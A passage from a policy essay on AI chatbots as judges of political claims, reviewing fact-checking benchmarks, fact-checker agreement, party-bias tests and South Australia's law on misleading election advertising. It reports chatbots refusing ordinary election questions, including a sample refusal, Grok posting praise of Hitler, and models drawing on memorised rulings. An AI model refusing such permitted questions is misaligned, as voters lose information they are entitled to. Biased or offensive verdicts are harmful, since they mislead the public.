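A six-point scale makes a model look worse than a choice between true and false would. If PolitiFact rated a claim "Mostly false", scoring by exact match counts a model's answer of "False" as just as wrong as "True". In 2023 Hoes, Altay and Bermeo tested an early OpenAI model that agreed with PolitiFact on nearly 70 per cent of claims when they merged the ratings into true and false. DeVerna and colleagues report that, on the full scale, the model matched only 10 per cent of the claims PolitiFact had rated "True" and 47 per cent of those rated "Mostly true". Testers could also report how far the model's ratings were from PolitiFact's, which would show how many of the mismatches were serious.

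Testing models on old claims can raise their scores, because their training data may include PolitiFact's articles on those claims. Memorization seems to have given the 15 models only limited help, since without search they scored at most 0.3 on claims whose ratings had long been public, though newer models may have memorized more.

Testing models on claims published after their training data ends only partly solves the problem. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that older public facts were enough to settle many recent claims. Testers learn little from such claims about how a model handles new evidence, though voters have no reason to mind if it answers correctly from old facts.

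### Facts, opinions and "no verdict"

*Fact-checking with Generative AI* (Kuznetsova et al., 2025) audited five models on 16,513 statements that journalists had checked. ChatGPT 4 and Google Gemini were more accurate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Meta's Llama, but overall performance was modest. The models were better at recognising false statements, especially about COVID-19, American political controversies and social issues. The researchers suggest that the companies' safeguards on sensitive topics may explain this.

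A model that doubts every statement about COVID-19 will catch all the false ones but also reject the true ones. If four in five test statements are false, a model that always answers "false" will be 80 per cent accurate. Testers therefore need to report accuracy on true and false claims separately.

The same problem makes a much larger multilingual test harder to interpret. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) gave five models 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages and asked them to label each one "true", "false" or "no verdict". GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73.3 per cent, but it returned "no verdict" on 43 per cent of the claims.

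The accuracy figure covers only the claims GPT-4o ruled on. Of all the claims, it judged about 42 per cent correctly and 15 per cent wrongly. The smallest Llama model declined to rule on only about 10 per cent, and judged roughly 57 per cent correctly and 32 per cent wrongly. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. Because the instructions offered "no verdict" as an answer, the figures do not show whether GPT-4o declined to rule because it lacked evidence or because it was avoiding the subject.

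All five models did better on claims worded as opinions than on claims worded as facts. GPT-4o scored 78.8 per cent on the opinions and 64.8 per cent on the facts. Saju and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to sort the claims, and it classed 60 per cent as opinions. But fact-checkers had rated all the claims, so many of these "opinions" presumably contained something checkable, as the complaint about the "GP patient tax" did.

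The researchers suspect that the models relied more on tone and plausibility than on knowledge. Another possible explanation is that fact-checkers had rated more of the opinion-like claims false, which would help a model that tends to answer "false" score higher on them without being any better at judging them. That tendency might also help explain why GPT-4o scored higher on claims made after its training data ended (80 per cent) than on earlier ones (73 per cent).

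Companies have released much stronger models since these tests, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### How often fact-checkers agree with each other

A model that matches PolitiFact's rating 70 per cent of the time agrees with PolitiFact about as often as Snopes, another American fact-checking organisation, does. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found 749 claims that both organisations had checked. They gave identical ratings to 69.6 per cent of them.

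The researchers read through the other 228 cases and found only one real contradiction. Most of the rest came from differences in rating scales, timing, emphasis or the exact claim. For example, Snopes and PolitiFact both found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21 per cent pay rise in 2022. Snopes rated the claim "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up.

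*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post* and found that they agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on claims in the range of "Half True" or "Mostly False". *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two organisations' ratings of how false President Trump's statements were and found a correlation of only 0.45, where 1 would be perfect.

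Markowitz and colleagues also report that PolitiFact and the newspaper agreed almost completely on whether a statement was false. Some of this agreement was guaranteed, because the newspaper's database listed only statements it considered false or misleading. Better evidence of agreement is that only one of the 64 statements PolitiFact had rated "True" or "Mostly true" appeared in the database.

Fact-checkers who work independently often disagree about the same social media posts. Renault and colleagues, in *@Grok Is This True?*, had professionals rate 100 posts that X users had asked chatbots about in 2025. The professionals agreed with each other 64.0 per cent of the time, and Grok's public answers agreed with them 54.5 per cent of the time. The gap almost disappeared in a later version of the study, which used 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the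 fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 per cent of the time, according to Wack and Warren (2026) in *Fact-check?*.

Agreeing with professional fact-checkers as closely as they agree with each other may not be a very demanding standard. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) showed 1,128 Americans only the headline and opening of 207 news articles. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups tracked the fact-checkers' ratings about as closely as the fact-checkers' ratings tracked one another, even though the fact-checkers had researched every article.

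### Results from 2026

In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) tested whether the job of the person posting a claim affected newer models' answers. On 10 October 2026, they gave 800 old PolitiFact claims to seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

That comparison measures whether a model treated different people alike, not how often its verdicts were right. Some of the claims would also test accuracy poorly, because the models received no date or original source. For example, the claim that Connecticut's "take on slot machines is 25 cents on the dollar" is hard to judge without knowing the year.

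Chatbots that can search do well on plain questions about recent news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions written from same-day BBC reports in February 2026. The best chatbots answered more than 90 per cent of the questions correctly in multiple-choice form, but did 11 to 13 per cent worse when they weren't given options. The questions all had settled answers, so the test did not cover claims such as "soft on crime", which have none.

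Chatbots did worse on questions about elections. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was nearly 52 per cent, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

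The 36 per cent figure is the share of chatbot answers with at least one mistake, not the share of facts that were wrong. Forum AI splits each answer into separate claims, and one mistake counts against the whole answer. If an answer made 20 claims and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, about a third of such answers would contain an error. The marking was lenient. The company's researchers reserve "false" for clear contradictions and mark ambiguous claims "true" (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *NewsBench*). AI judges do most of the marking, after calibration against human experts.

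Other results depend heavily on the questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28 per cent of the time in January 2026. That summer, researchers from NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested chatbots with 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The two tests used different claims, so they do not show that chatbots improved.

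To test models before they can look up the answer, reporters at the British charity Full Fact have, since February 2026, asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about a claim just before publishing their own fact-check of it. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, but without the number of questions asked, this does not give an error rate. Many errors concerned fake or mislabelled images. In one error closer to the cases that South Australia's commissioner decides, Grok wrongly said that the party Reform UK had not promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales.

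Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google staff tried them. OpenAI also said the test did not reflect ordinary use of ChatGPT. After Full Fact published its articles, several models gave corrected answers, often citing those articles. The models that received PolitiFact summaries also did better with human fact-checking to draw on.

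Wack and Warren collected Grok's public answers on X from January and February 2026. Grok judged 19,042 posts true or false and called 51.4 per cent of them true. A Perplexity model given a sample agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones, excluding claims the Perplexity model could not resolve. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because two models can agree when they draw on the same unreliable page.

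The even split affects how far users can trust a verdict. A judge who is right 85 per cent of the time will be right in 59 per cent of "false" verdicts if one claim in five is false, but in 85 per cent of them if half the claims are. If Grok's split is roughly correct, an imperfect judge's "false" verdicts are much more reliable on the claims people ask about than they would be on everything a campaign publishes.

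None of these 2026 studies repeats the 15-model comparison with current models, web search and supplied evidence, and none covers the strongest models commercially available at the end of the year.

### A biased judge or more false claims

Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Professional fact-checkers and lay crowds had shown the same pattern in earlier studies. This could mean that Republican-leaning accounts post more false claims or that all these judges share a bias, and verdict counts alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

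The table gives an invented example with 1,000 claims from each party. The even-handed judge correctly classifies 85 per cent of each party's true claims and 85 per cent of its false ones. The biased judge also identifies 85 per cent of false claims, but it rejects far too many of Party A's true ones.

| | Even-handed judge: Party A | Even-handed judge: Party B | Biased judge: Party A | Biased judge: Party B |
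|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 400 | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| False claims the judge calls false | 340 | 170 | 255 | 255 |
| True claims the judge calls false | 90 | 120 | 175 | 35 |
| All verdicts of "false" | 430 | 290 | 430 | 290 |
| Share of true claims the judge calls false | 15% | 15% | 25% | 5% |

Both judges call 430 of Party A's claims and 290 of Party B's false. The bias appears only in the last row, so a study has to compare the parties on true claims and false claims separately.

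Comparing a model's error rates for each party requires an answer key that doesn't share the model's bias. If PolitiFact were too hard on one party and a model copied its ratings, the model would look fair. The choice of claims can also distort the result. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) examined 35,014 statements from PolitiFact and Snopes and found asymmetries in the false statements about politicians that the two sites cover. If the archives hold mostly blatant falsehoods from one party and subtle ones from the other, even a fair model will have different error rates for the two parties.

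Testers don't need an answer key if they keep the claim the same and change who makes it. AlDahoul and Zaki attributed the same post to people with different jobs, such as a line cook or an accountant. None of the seven commercial models treated posts from people in lower-status jobs as more suspect. Information about the author did affect the models' judgements, because they treated a post as more suspect when fact-checkers had rated two of the author's earlier posts false. AlDahoul and Zaki also cite other research in which changing a speaker's party shifted models' judgements of identical content.

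This method works only for claims that either party could plausibly make, which is why AlDahoul and Zaki included party labels only on politically neutral claims. A model could pass this test and still judge one side's usual arguments about abortion or tax too harshly, regardless of who made them.

There is little direct evidence on whether the models' errors favor one party. Forum AI found that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left while Grok's mostly leaned right, but it assessed how the chatbots framed their answers, not whether their verdicts were correct. The sources GPT models cited in the 15-model test also leaned left, and nearly all were credible.

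In a German test, *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a GPT model that knew the correct facts rejected false claims linked to the far-right AfD most often, in 57 per cent of cases, followed by those linked to the left-wing party Die Linke, at 52 per cent. The model may therefore have been reacting to how extreme a party was rather than to its side. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), a small Llama model declined to write passages supporting claims about Trump, but its final verdicts barely changed when the researchers varied the evidence it retrieved. None of these studies reports how often a 2026 model wrongly rejects true claims from each party.

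### A test on past rulings

None of the studies described here tests models on claims that an electoral commission or court has ruled on. Such a test would score models against official rulings instead of PolitiFact's ratings, and it could use rulings that applied a written legal standard.

For each South Australian case, the tester would give the model the file as it stood on the day of the decision. The file would contain the whole advertisement, the complaint, the advertiser's reply and any public documents that already existed. The model would then apply each requirement of section 113 in turn, and could answer that the case cannot be decided from the file.

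Marking each step separately would show where a model goes wrong. For the "soft on crime" leaflets, the model should recognise an opinion and stop there. For the claim of $5 million in overspending, it should find an error but judge it not material. Rerunning each case with only the disputed sentence, which is what a typical chatbot user supplies, would show how much worse the model does.

Keeping the ruling from the model is hard because the model may have read about the case in training. In an example from *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), researchers asked the model Qwen3.5-35B to predict, as if it were 1 September 2018, whether Elon Musk would face sanctions over a tweet about buying out Tesla. The model cited the $20 million fine from a settlement reached four weeks after that date. By the researchers' measure, nearly half of the reasoning behind its answer depended on information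 from after 1 September.

A tester can check whether a model is repeating a memorized ruling by changing the facts of the case. In the ambulance ramping case, for example, the tester could lower every earlier monthly figure below the 1,522 hours of February 2022. "Worse than ever" would then be accurate, and a model that still found a breach would probably be repeating the real decision. For new complaints, the commission could follow Full Fact's example by getting the model's answer before ruling, and keep that answer sealed so it does not influence the commissioner.

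The test must also include rejected complaints. In 2022 the commissioner acted on 24 of 117 complaints, so a model that rejected every complaint would have agreed with the commissioner 79 per cent of the time. Few files on rejected complaints become public, so the commission would have to release them.

Officials make mistakes too, and judges disagree, as all ten did in some respect over the Nkandla message. A few election lawyers who did not know the rulings could therefore judge the same files. If they agreed with the commissioner in 80 per cent of cases, nobody should expect a model to reach 95 per cent. Where the model and the commissioner differed, the lawyers could read both sets of reasons and say which was better.

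One election provides too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely. A model that correctly identified 20 of the 24 successful complaints from 2022 would score 83 per cent, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 93 per cent. Adding cases from earlier elections would narrow that range, but the older and better known a case is, the more likely the ruling was in the model's training data.

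## Whether the judge is impartial, and who accepts it

Matching every past ruling in South Australia would do little to make a model acceptable to Liberal voters who believed it favoured Labor. A judge is impartial if its rulings would stay the same when the parties changed places, and it is accepted as impartial if people, including those who lose, regard its rulings as fair. Testers can measure impartiality by examining decisions, but they have to ask the people affected whether they accept the judge. A judge can have either quality without the other. For example, a biased judge may keep everyone's trust for years if nobody examines its decisions.

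Most of the evidence about electoral commissions concerns acceptance.

### What the parties said about their commissions

All the South Australians Ng interviewed said that ruling on advertisements had not harmed their commission's reputation for impartiality. Jay Weatherill, the former premier, thought it had probably helped. The interviewees in Canberra said the same of their own commission, including Ash van Dijk, the secretary of the Labor Party, which had lost the only ruling of the 2024 campaign. That makes his view stronger evidence, but Labor formed the government after the election two days later, and a party that had narrowly lost the election might have been less generous.

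A 2019 study by Alan Renwick and Michela Palese offers some support from outside the interviews. They looked through media reports about section 113 and found no direct accusation that the commission was biased, according to the Susan McKinnon Foundation. They found one politician who had called the commissioner "utterly corrupt" in parliament and later withdrew the remark. Politicians who lose a ruling have a motive to complain about the commission, so the near absence of such complaints is significant.

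The interviews are a weaker guide to public trust. Ng's first 21 interviewees were four former premiers, a former attorney-general, two members of parliament, five electoral commissioners, four party directors or secretaries, two lawyers, an advertiser and two people from civil society groups. Ng approached people who knew the subject and asked them to suggest others, and the final report drew on 34 interviews of this kind. This is a sensible way to learn how a law works in practice, but none of these groups represents ordinary voters, and two of the people who vouched for South Australia's commission had helped to run it. Ng also spoke to people in Victoria and New South Wales, but mainly about whether they wanted such a law. The study therefore can't show whether South Australians trust their commission more or less than they would without section 113.

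The party figures in Canberra described three complaints, and Ng told a committee of the territory's Legislative Assembly in December 2025 that there had been three in total. But the commission had received 32 and upheld one, according to the committee's final report of June 2026. South Australia has about four times as many voters, so Canberra's rate of complaints was close to South Australia's in 2022. The impression that Canberra had hardly used its law was therefore wrong. The party figures' accounts also don't cover the views of the people who made the other 29 complaints, none of which was upheld, and some of those people may think less of the commissioner.

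Polling by the Australia Institute found that 84 per cent of Australians support truth-in-political-advertising laws. People can support a law without trusting the official who applies it, and they may change their minds once that official rules against their own party. McKinnon (2025), the foundation that paid for Ng's study, told the Canberra committee that its research on public attitudes to these laws was still in progress.

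### Whether the laws silenced anyone

A law chills speech if people hold back lawful statements because they fear breaking it. Ng's interviewees in both places said this had not happened. Mike Rann, another former premier, said that people who object on these grounds want "a licence to lie". Dee Madigan, who has written advertisements for 24 election campaigns around Australia, said her South Australian advertisements were no different from the rest.

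Madigan's remark comes closest in the study to comparing places, but it is hard to reconcile with what other interviewees said. A former party official told Ng that campaigns elsewhere "are run in a way that would not be possible in South Australia". Both could be right if Madigan's advertisements were accurate anyway and the law deterred only false ones. Weatherill, who had since joined McKinnon, took roughly this view before the Canberra committee, saying that the laws had "a chilling impact" on the worst lies.

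In his interview with Ng, Weatherill dismissed the worry about free speech, arguing that people should not say things they cannot justify factually. That is a reason to want some claims held back, but it does not show that those claims are false. Suppose a nurse tells an opposition party about a real but secret plan to close a ward. The party's lawyers may remove the claim from a leaflet because the nurse refuses to be named and the party has no document to support it. No complaint or ruling would record the removal, and the party's secretary might remember it only as ordinary caution. A researcher could learn more by asking parties for the drafts their lawyers rejected and checking, some years later, how many of the claims were true.

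The evidence from Canberra is also mixed. Andrew Braddock, a Greens member of the Assembly, thought the 2024 campaign was "a little bit more tempered" than earlier ones. But every party official Ng interviewed there said their party had not changed how it checked advertisements, so the law may not explain the calmer tone.

Mark Fletcher, one of two critics whom the committee cited, argued that these laws encourage campaigns to replace checkable claims with vague predictions, such as that the other party "will do something awful". If Fletcher is right, voters learn less from campaigns that say as much as before. To detect this, someone would have to compare the share of checkable statements in South Australian advertisements with the share in other states. Counting complaints or asking about free speech would not be enough. The other critic, Matt Watts, thought honest campaigners would have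 extra work while determined liars ignored the law.

### The case for keeping commissions out

Victoria's electoral commission told a state inquiry in 2020 that it did not consider itself an "arbiter of 'truth'". Its staff know how people enrol and vote, and they correct false claims about those things. But a campaign can centre on electricity prices or hospital staffing, subjects on which they have no special knowledge. Weatherill, who supports the South Australian law, conceded this point. Matt Phillips, the acting commissioner in New South Wales, worried that judging political claims would take staff away from running the election and make the agency look political.

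Mick Sherry, South Australia's commissioner, told Ng that the job puts him in an uncomfortable position because it draws him into political debate during the campaign and leaves him less time for the rest of the election. He still thinks the law works well.

The objection is most serious on election night, when the office that ruled on the advertisements has to announce who won and the losing side has to believe the count. Widespread doubt about the count could damage the whole election, whereas a misleading leaflet may change some votes. On this argument, four decades of calm in one state are weak evidence that the arrangement is safe, because the harm would come in a single close and bitter contest. The Australian Electoral Commission, which runs federal elections, has also noted that a state election is "tiny" compared with a federal one.

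But a commission can come under attack even if it doesn't rule on advertisements. In 2023, before the referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, the federal opposition attacked the impartiality of the Australian Electoral Commission, which had no power to judge whether campaign claims were true. The commission responded by publishing a register of false statements about the voting process. It is hard to know whether judging campaign claims would have made the attacks worse, though a commission that had recently ruled against the opposition would have been an easier target.

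Canberra's commissioner, Damian Cantwell, shares the Victorian view but has to apply the law anyway. In November 2025 he told the Assembly committee that the commission had not wanted the role because of the risk to its impartiality. He also denied being "the arbiter of truth", saying that under the law he decides whether an advertisement is misleading, not whether it is true or false.

That distinction is weak, because Canberra's law, like section 113, requires a statement to be inaccurate as well as misleading. The ACT Electoral Commission's *Answer to question taken on notice*, which Cantwell approved two weeks after the hearing, calls deciding factual accuracy "central to the process". When an AI model labels a post "misleading" or "missing context", the label also depends on a decision about the facts. The model's designers are responsible for that decision, though AI companies may be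 tempted to avoid responsibility by choosing a softer word.

### Other people who could do the job

Reformers have suggested several others who could judge political advertising. Julian Burnside and Ken Coghill favoured the courts, which already decide whether commercial advertising is misleading. The federal committee that recommended repealing the 1984 law had objected that political advertising calls for political judgement. That objection is less troublesome than Rann's, because Australian judges already decide disputed elections without much harm to their standing. Rann thought the election would be over by the time a court ruled.

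In 2016 the legal scholar Graeme Orr proposed a panel of respected former politicians to judge political advertising. Its members would understand the give and take of a campaign better than judges do, and might be quicker to recognise an exaggeration that nobody takes literally. In a survey by the Australia Institute, only 7 per cent chose such a panel, compared with 27 per cent for judges and magistrates, 26 per cent for electoral commissions and 21 per cent for an industry body. No option came close to a majority, so many people would have preferred a different judge, whichever was chosen.

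A separate complaints body would leave the commission free to run the election and keep anger about rulings from extending to the vote count. A federal committee rejected the idea in 1997 because it thought the electoral commission had overstated the danger to its neutrality. A separate body would also have little to do between elections, so Ng suggests attaching it to an existing tribunal, whose staff could do other work for most of the cycle.

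The federal bill of 2024 tried to combine these ideas. Its Electoral Communications Panel would have had a retired Federal Court judge as chair and three to 14 other members. If someone reported a possible breach during the election period, the chair would have picked at least three members to investigate it, and could have demanded documents from anyone likely to hold them. The officials who count the votes would not have made the decision.

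The design had two weaknesses. The panel would still have belonged to the Australian Electoral Commission, so an unpopular ruling might have hurt the commission anyway. The Governor-General would also have appointed the members on the minister's recommendation, so the government would have chosen who judged its opponents' advertising. Parliament could have required the opposition to agree to each appointment, but the two sides might not have agreed on anyone.

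### How a ruling earns respect

Parties mostly comply with rulings they dislike, partly because of how the commissioners reach them. The complaint about Labor's advertisement misquoting Leanne Castley arrived at 10.25 pm on 1 October 2024. Staff found the advertisement and Castley's original words, wrote to Labor for its side, and then asked where the advertisement had run. On 17 October Cantwell directed Labor to stop publishing it and to retract it in set words. Labor published the retraction the next morning, and by noon the commission had confirmed that Labor had complied.

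A year later Ed Cocks, the Liberal who chaired the committee, asked Cantwell why this had taken so long, and the commission had to explain each step in writing. It could not say how long each step took, but it attributed much of the delay to giving the advertiser a fair hearing.

The table compares this kind of ruling with a chatbot's answer to a private question about the same advertisement.

| Source of authority | Electoral commissioner | Chatbot |
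|---|---|---|
| Notice to the speaker | Writes to the advertiser | None |
| Chance to reply | Considers the advertiser's response before ruling | Sees only what the speaker has already published |
| Stated reasons | Applies a written test, but does not always publish full reasons | Usually explains its answer and can expand on it |
| Precedent | Can follow court decisions on the same words | May answer the next user differently |
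| Appeal | Possible in court in South Australia, according to Rann; Canberra's parties complained that they had none | The user can object, but the speaker is absent |
| Named decision-maker | A public official who answers to parliament | A company, and no individual who made the decision |

Chatbots do best at giving reasons for their verdicts. The Australia Institute's *2024 ACT election* (2025) recommends that Canberra's commission publish the reasons for its findings, and a chatbot will give its reasons to anyone who asks. But an explanation deserves trust only if it is the real basis for the verdict. A tester can check this by changing the fact the model says it relied on. For example, a model might call the Castley advertisement inaccurate because of her original words. If it gives the same verdict when the tester supplies a transcript in which she did call for a ban, those words were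 not the real basis for its verdict.

A company could fairly easily add precedent by publishing its written test for political claims with worked examples, much as *Hanna v Sibbons* shows parties how to present an opponent's speeches. Campaigns could then predict the model's answer, and critics could point to any answer that departed from the examples.

Appeals are harder to arrange. A user may get the model to change its verdict by objecting repeatedly, without offering new evidence, while the party whose advertisement the model called false can't take part in the conversation. The company could accept evidence from anyone the model had judged, correct later answers where the evidence was good, and publish a record of the changes. It would need to treat a minor candidate's evidence as seriously as a governing party's, or the procedure would favour those who could afford lawyers.

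These safeguards matter a great deal when a platform attaches the model's verdict to a candidate's post in the last week of a campaign, though few of them matter when someone casually asks about an old leaflet.

### What the developers promise

Anthropic trains its model, Claude, with a document it calls a constitution. The version published in January 2026 says that people across the political spectrum should rightly see Claude as fair, which covers both impartiality and acceptance. By default, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral words to loaded ones and not volunteer political opinions. It should also stay accurate on sensitive subjects, so it should not treat a false claim as half true for the sake of balance.

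Under OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, its models should take an objective point of view. Where people disagree, the models should describe the significant positions fairly and give each attention according to its support. Someone still has to decide how much support a position has, and the parties in a campaign will often dispute that.

xAI began publishing the standing instructions for its chatbot, Grok, in 2025. That July they told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. The company removed the second instruction after Grok posted praise of Hitler. The first named no party, but it could still shift verdicts on political claims by changing which sources Grok believed. Outsiders could see this only because xAI had published the text.

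Google was the most cautious of the four. From 2024 it restricted which election questions Gemini would answer, although Forum AI was able to test the chatbot's answers about elections in 2026.

These documents state what the companies intend. Like a commissioner's assurance that the office is neutral, they don't prove impartiality. Two of the companies have also published tests.

### Mirror-image questions

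A paired-prompt test gives a model two mirror-image requests in separate conversations. One might ask for an essay on why Labor has the better hospital policy, and the other for an essay on why the Liberals do. A grader then compares the answers. If the model writes five confident paragraphs for Labor and two hesitant ones for the Liberals, it fails that pair, even if each answer would look acceptable alone.

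In November 2025 Anthropic reported results from 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. It rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed on 95 per cent of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97, Grok 4 on 96, GPT-5 on 89 and Meta's Llama 4 on 66. The main grader was another version of Claude, so readers may doubt the results for the same reason they may doubt a commissioner who vouches for the commission. Anthropic partly addressed this by repeating the grading with GPT-5, which gave broadly similar results, and by publishing the test so that others could run it. All these models have since been replaced.

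OpenAI had described a different test the month before. It wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from five positions ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader checked the answers for faults such as dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, covering only one side or refusing without good reason. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's actual answers showed signs of political bias. The rate among political answers could be much higher, because most people ask ChatGPT about other things. If one answer in 100 were about politics, up to one political answer in 100 could be biased under the same estimate.

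Both tests mainly measure how a model discusses politics. A model could write equally good essays for Labor and the Liberals and still wrongly confirm that ambulance ramping was "worse than ever". It could also pass by being equally evasive with both sides, which is why Anthropic counted refusals separately.

A deeper difficulty is that political claims from opposing sides are seldom fully comparable. In South Australia in 2021, each major party alleged that the other had a plan, in one case for secret health cuts and in the other for an extension of the O-Bahn busway. The commissioner ruled against both claims, but the lack of evidence counted more heavily against the Liberals' busway claim, so a careful model should treat the two differently. A grader who expected matching answers would count that difference as bias.

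The pairs also cover only two sides, so they could miss a model that treats the two major parties identically but dismisses everyone else. Disputes over political advertising involve smaller parties and independents too. The misleading Liberal advertisement of 1997 targeted people considering a vote for independents or the Democrats, and Canberra's independents had their own complaint against Labor.

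A tester checking verdicts on claims could do more than change the speaker's name, by writing a complete fictional case, with the advertisement, the official figures and the advertiser's reply, and then swapping the parties throughout. Giving the same verdict in both versions is close to what impartiality means.

### Equal tests and unequal totals

An impartial judge may rule against one party more often than another. If one party publishes twice as many false claims, applying the same test to everyone should produce about twice as many findings against it. Canberra's commissioner upheld one complaint in 2024, and it was against Labor. To make the findings equal, he would have had to rule against a party whose advertisements, as far as the complaints showed, had not broken the law.

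A judge who balanced the totals would also be easy to exploit. A party could lie freely, knowing that its opponent would receive a similar number of bad verdicts. Weatherill described a similar tactic aimed at public opinion, in which parties that expect a serious finding against them look for a trivial breach by the other side so that they can say "a pox on both your houses".

But the public sees only the verdicts. If nine out of ten go against one party, its supporters will suspect the judge of bias. They are also the people most likely to have believed the party's false claims, so if they ignore the judge, its rulings won't reach the people they could help most. A company also has a commercial reason to care about this, as does any vendor subject to the American order on ideological neutrality.

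This is a good argument for making a judge with lopsided verdicts explain its reasoning, but it does not justify a quota. Shading verdicts to keep one party's supporters listening would mean telling them something false, and they would have good reason to stop listening if they found out.

Besides comparing error rates, a company whose model rules mostly against one party could ask supporters of each party to review a sample of verdicts with the names removed. Reviewers would sometimes guess the party anyway, since anyone in Adelaide would know which party was accused of wanting a busway. But if most Liberal reviewers agreed with the findings against Liberal advertisements after reading the evidence, that would answer the charge of bias better than equal numbers of findings against each party could.

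## Fact-checking, refusing and labelling compared

A model can respond to a political claim by explaining a verdict, declining to give one, or attaching a short label. The choice affects the advertiser, the reader and the public record, even when supporters of every party accept the model as fair and it has all the facts right.

### The nearest legal acts

| | Label | Fact-check | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
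| Speaker | Suffers a public mark beside the claim, usually without a chance to answer first | Faces reasoned criticism, but may never see it if the chat is private | Carries on unchallenged |
| Reader | Gets a quick warning with few reasons | Gets evidence to weigh | Learns nothing new about the claim |
| Public record | Gains a short verdict for as long as the post stays up | Gains a reasoned answer only if the reply is public | Gains nothing |
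| Nearest legal act | A bare finding of a breach | A reasoned decision | A complaint dismissed without reasons |

A label works much like a headline saying the commissioner found an advertisement misleading. But the commissioner rules on one complaint at a time and hears the advertiser first, while a platform can label thousands of posts in a day without asking anyone. Users may well assume that a platform that labels some posts has checked the rest, though few people would take a finding against one advertisement as approval of all the others.

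A good fact-check resembles the judgment about the Liberals' 1997 advertisement on preferences, because a reader can follow the reasoning and disagree with a particular step. Unlike a judgment, a fact-check binds nobody. Some fact-checks also lack this reasoning, which makes them closer to labels. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4 per cent of Grok's answers on X named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 per cent referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

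The comparison is weakest for refusals. A commissioner who dismisses a complaint has read it and compared the advertisement with the law, so the advertiser can announce that the commissioner found no breach. A chatbot that refuses has usually not examined the claim, so neither side can fairly cite the refusal as support. The refusal is more like a court declining to hear a case. Abstention is closer to a dismissal, since the commissioner also closes cases when there is too little evidence to decide them.

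### The $302 promise

In October 2017 the South Australian Liberals promised that their energy plan would cut the average household's power costs by $302 a year by 2021–22. The plan included a new power line to New South Wales and subsidised household batteries. The party was still using the claim in automated phone calls in March 2018, when the commissioner, Mick Sherry, ruled against it.

InDaily's *Marshall doubles down on energy claims as Electoral Commissioner flexes muscles* quotes Sherry's letter, in which he wrote that about $230 of the saving would "eventuate whether the plan is implemented or not". That was roughly three-quarters of the promised saving. The remaining $72 or so is close to what the party's own modelling credited to its measures.

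Steven Marshall, the Liberal leader, stood by the promise. He said that Sherry was not disputing the $302 figure and that the party had been open about its plan. According to SBS, he pointed out that the party had published the full modelling report. The modelling did forecast a fall of that size. But if the modelling was right, a household would save about $230 even if the Liberals lost and nobody carried out their plan. The advertising gave only the total, and voters choosing between the parties needed to know how much of the saving depended on the Liberals' plan.

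The table shows how a model might have answered a voter in the last days of the campaign, after the ruling.

| Response | Good version | Bad version |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check | "This is misleading. The modelling forecasts a saving of $302 a year by 2021–22, but about $230 of that would come without the Liberal plan. The plan itself adds roughly $70. The electoral commissioner has asked the party to retract the claim. Steven Marshall stands by it and says the $302 total is not in dispute. All these figures are forecasts." | "True. Independent modelling by ACIL Allen confirms that the Liberal plan will save households $302 a year." |
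| Label | "About $230 of this $302 would be saved without the plan" | "Disputed" |
| Refusal | "I don't give verdicts on election promises, whichever party makes them. The electoral commissioner has ruled on this one, and the Liberals have published their modelling. Look for how much it expects households to save without the plan." | "I can't discuss elections. Please consult official sources." |

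The bad fact-check is dangerous because it cites a real source. A model could also make the opposite error by answering "False, Marshall lied". The $302 figure was in the modelling, and Sherry made no finding about what Marshall believed. The evidence about Marshall's belief was better than usual, though, because Marshall had conceded the point at a press conference on 10 October 2017 and the party kept using the figure. A model can report the concession and its date, and let the user decide what to call it.

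"Disputed" applies to almost every election promise, so it gives the reader very little information. The good label is hardly longer than a slogan and contains the one fact that changes the meaning of the claim.

In the good refusal, the model leaves out little more than the subtraction. It also explains that the rule covers every party, which makes the refusal easier to accept. But a busy voter has to go to a consultant's report for a number the model could have given in a sentence. In the bad refusal, the model doesn't even mention that an official has ruled on the claim.

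An AI model could have found the right answer without the ruling, because the modelling was available in October, five months earlier. A careful fact-check at that time could have reached voters long before Sherry's letter did.

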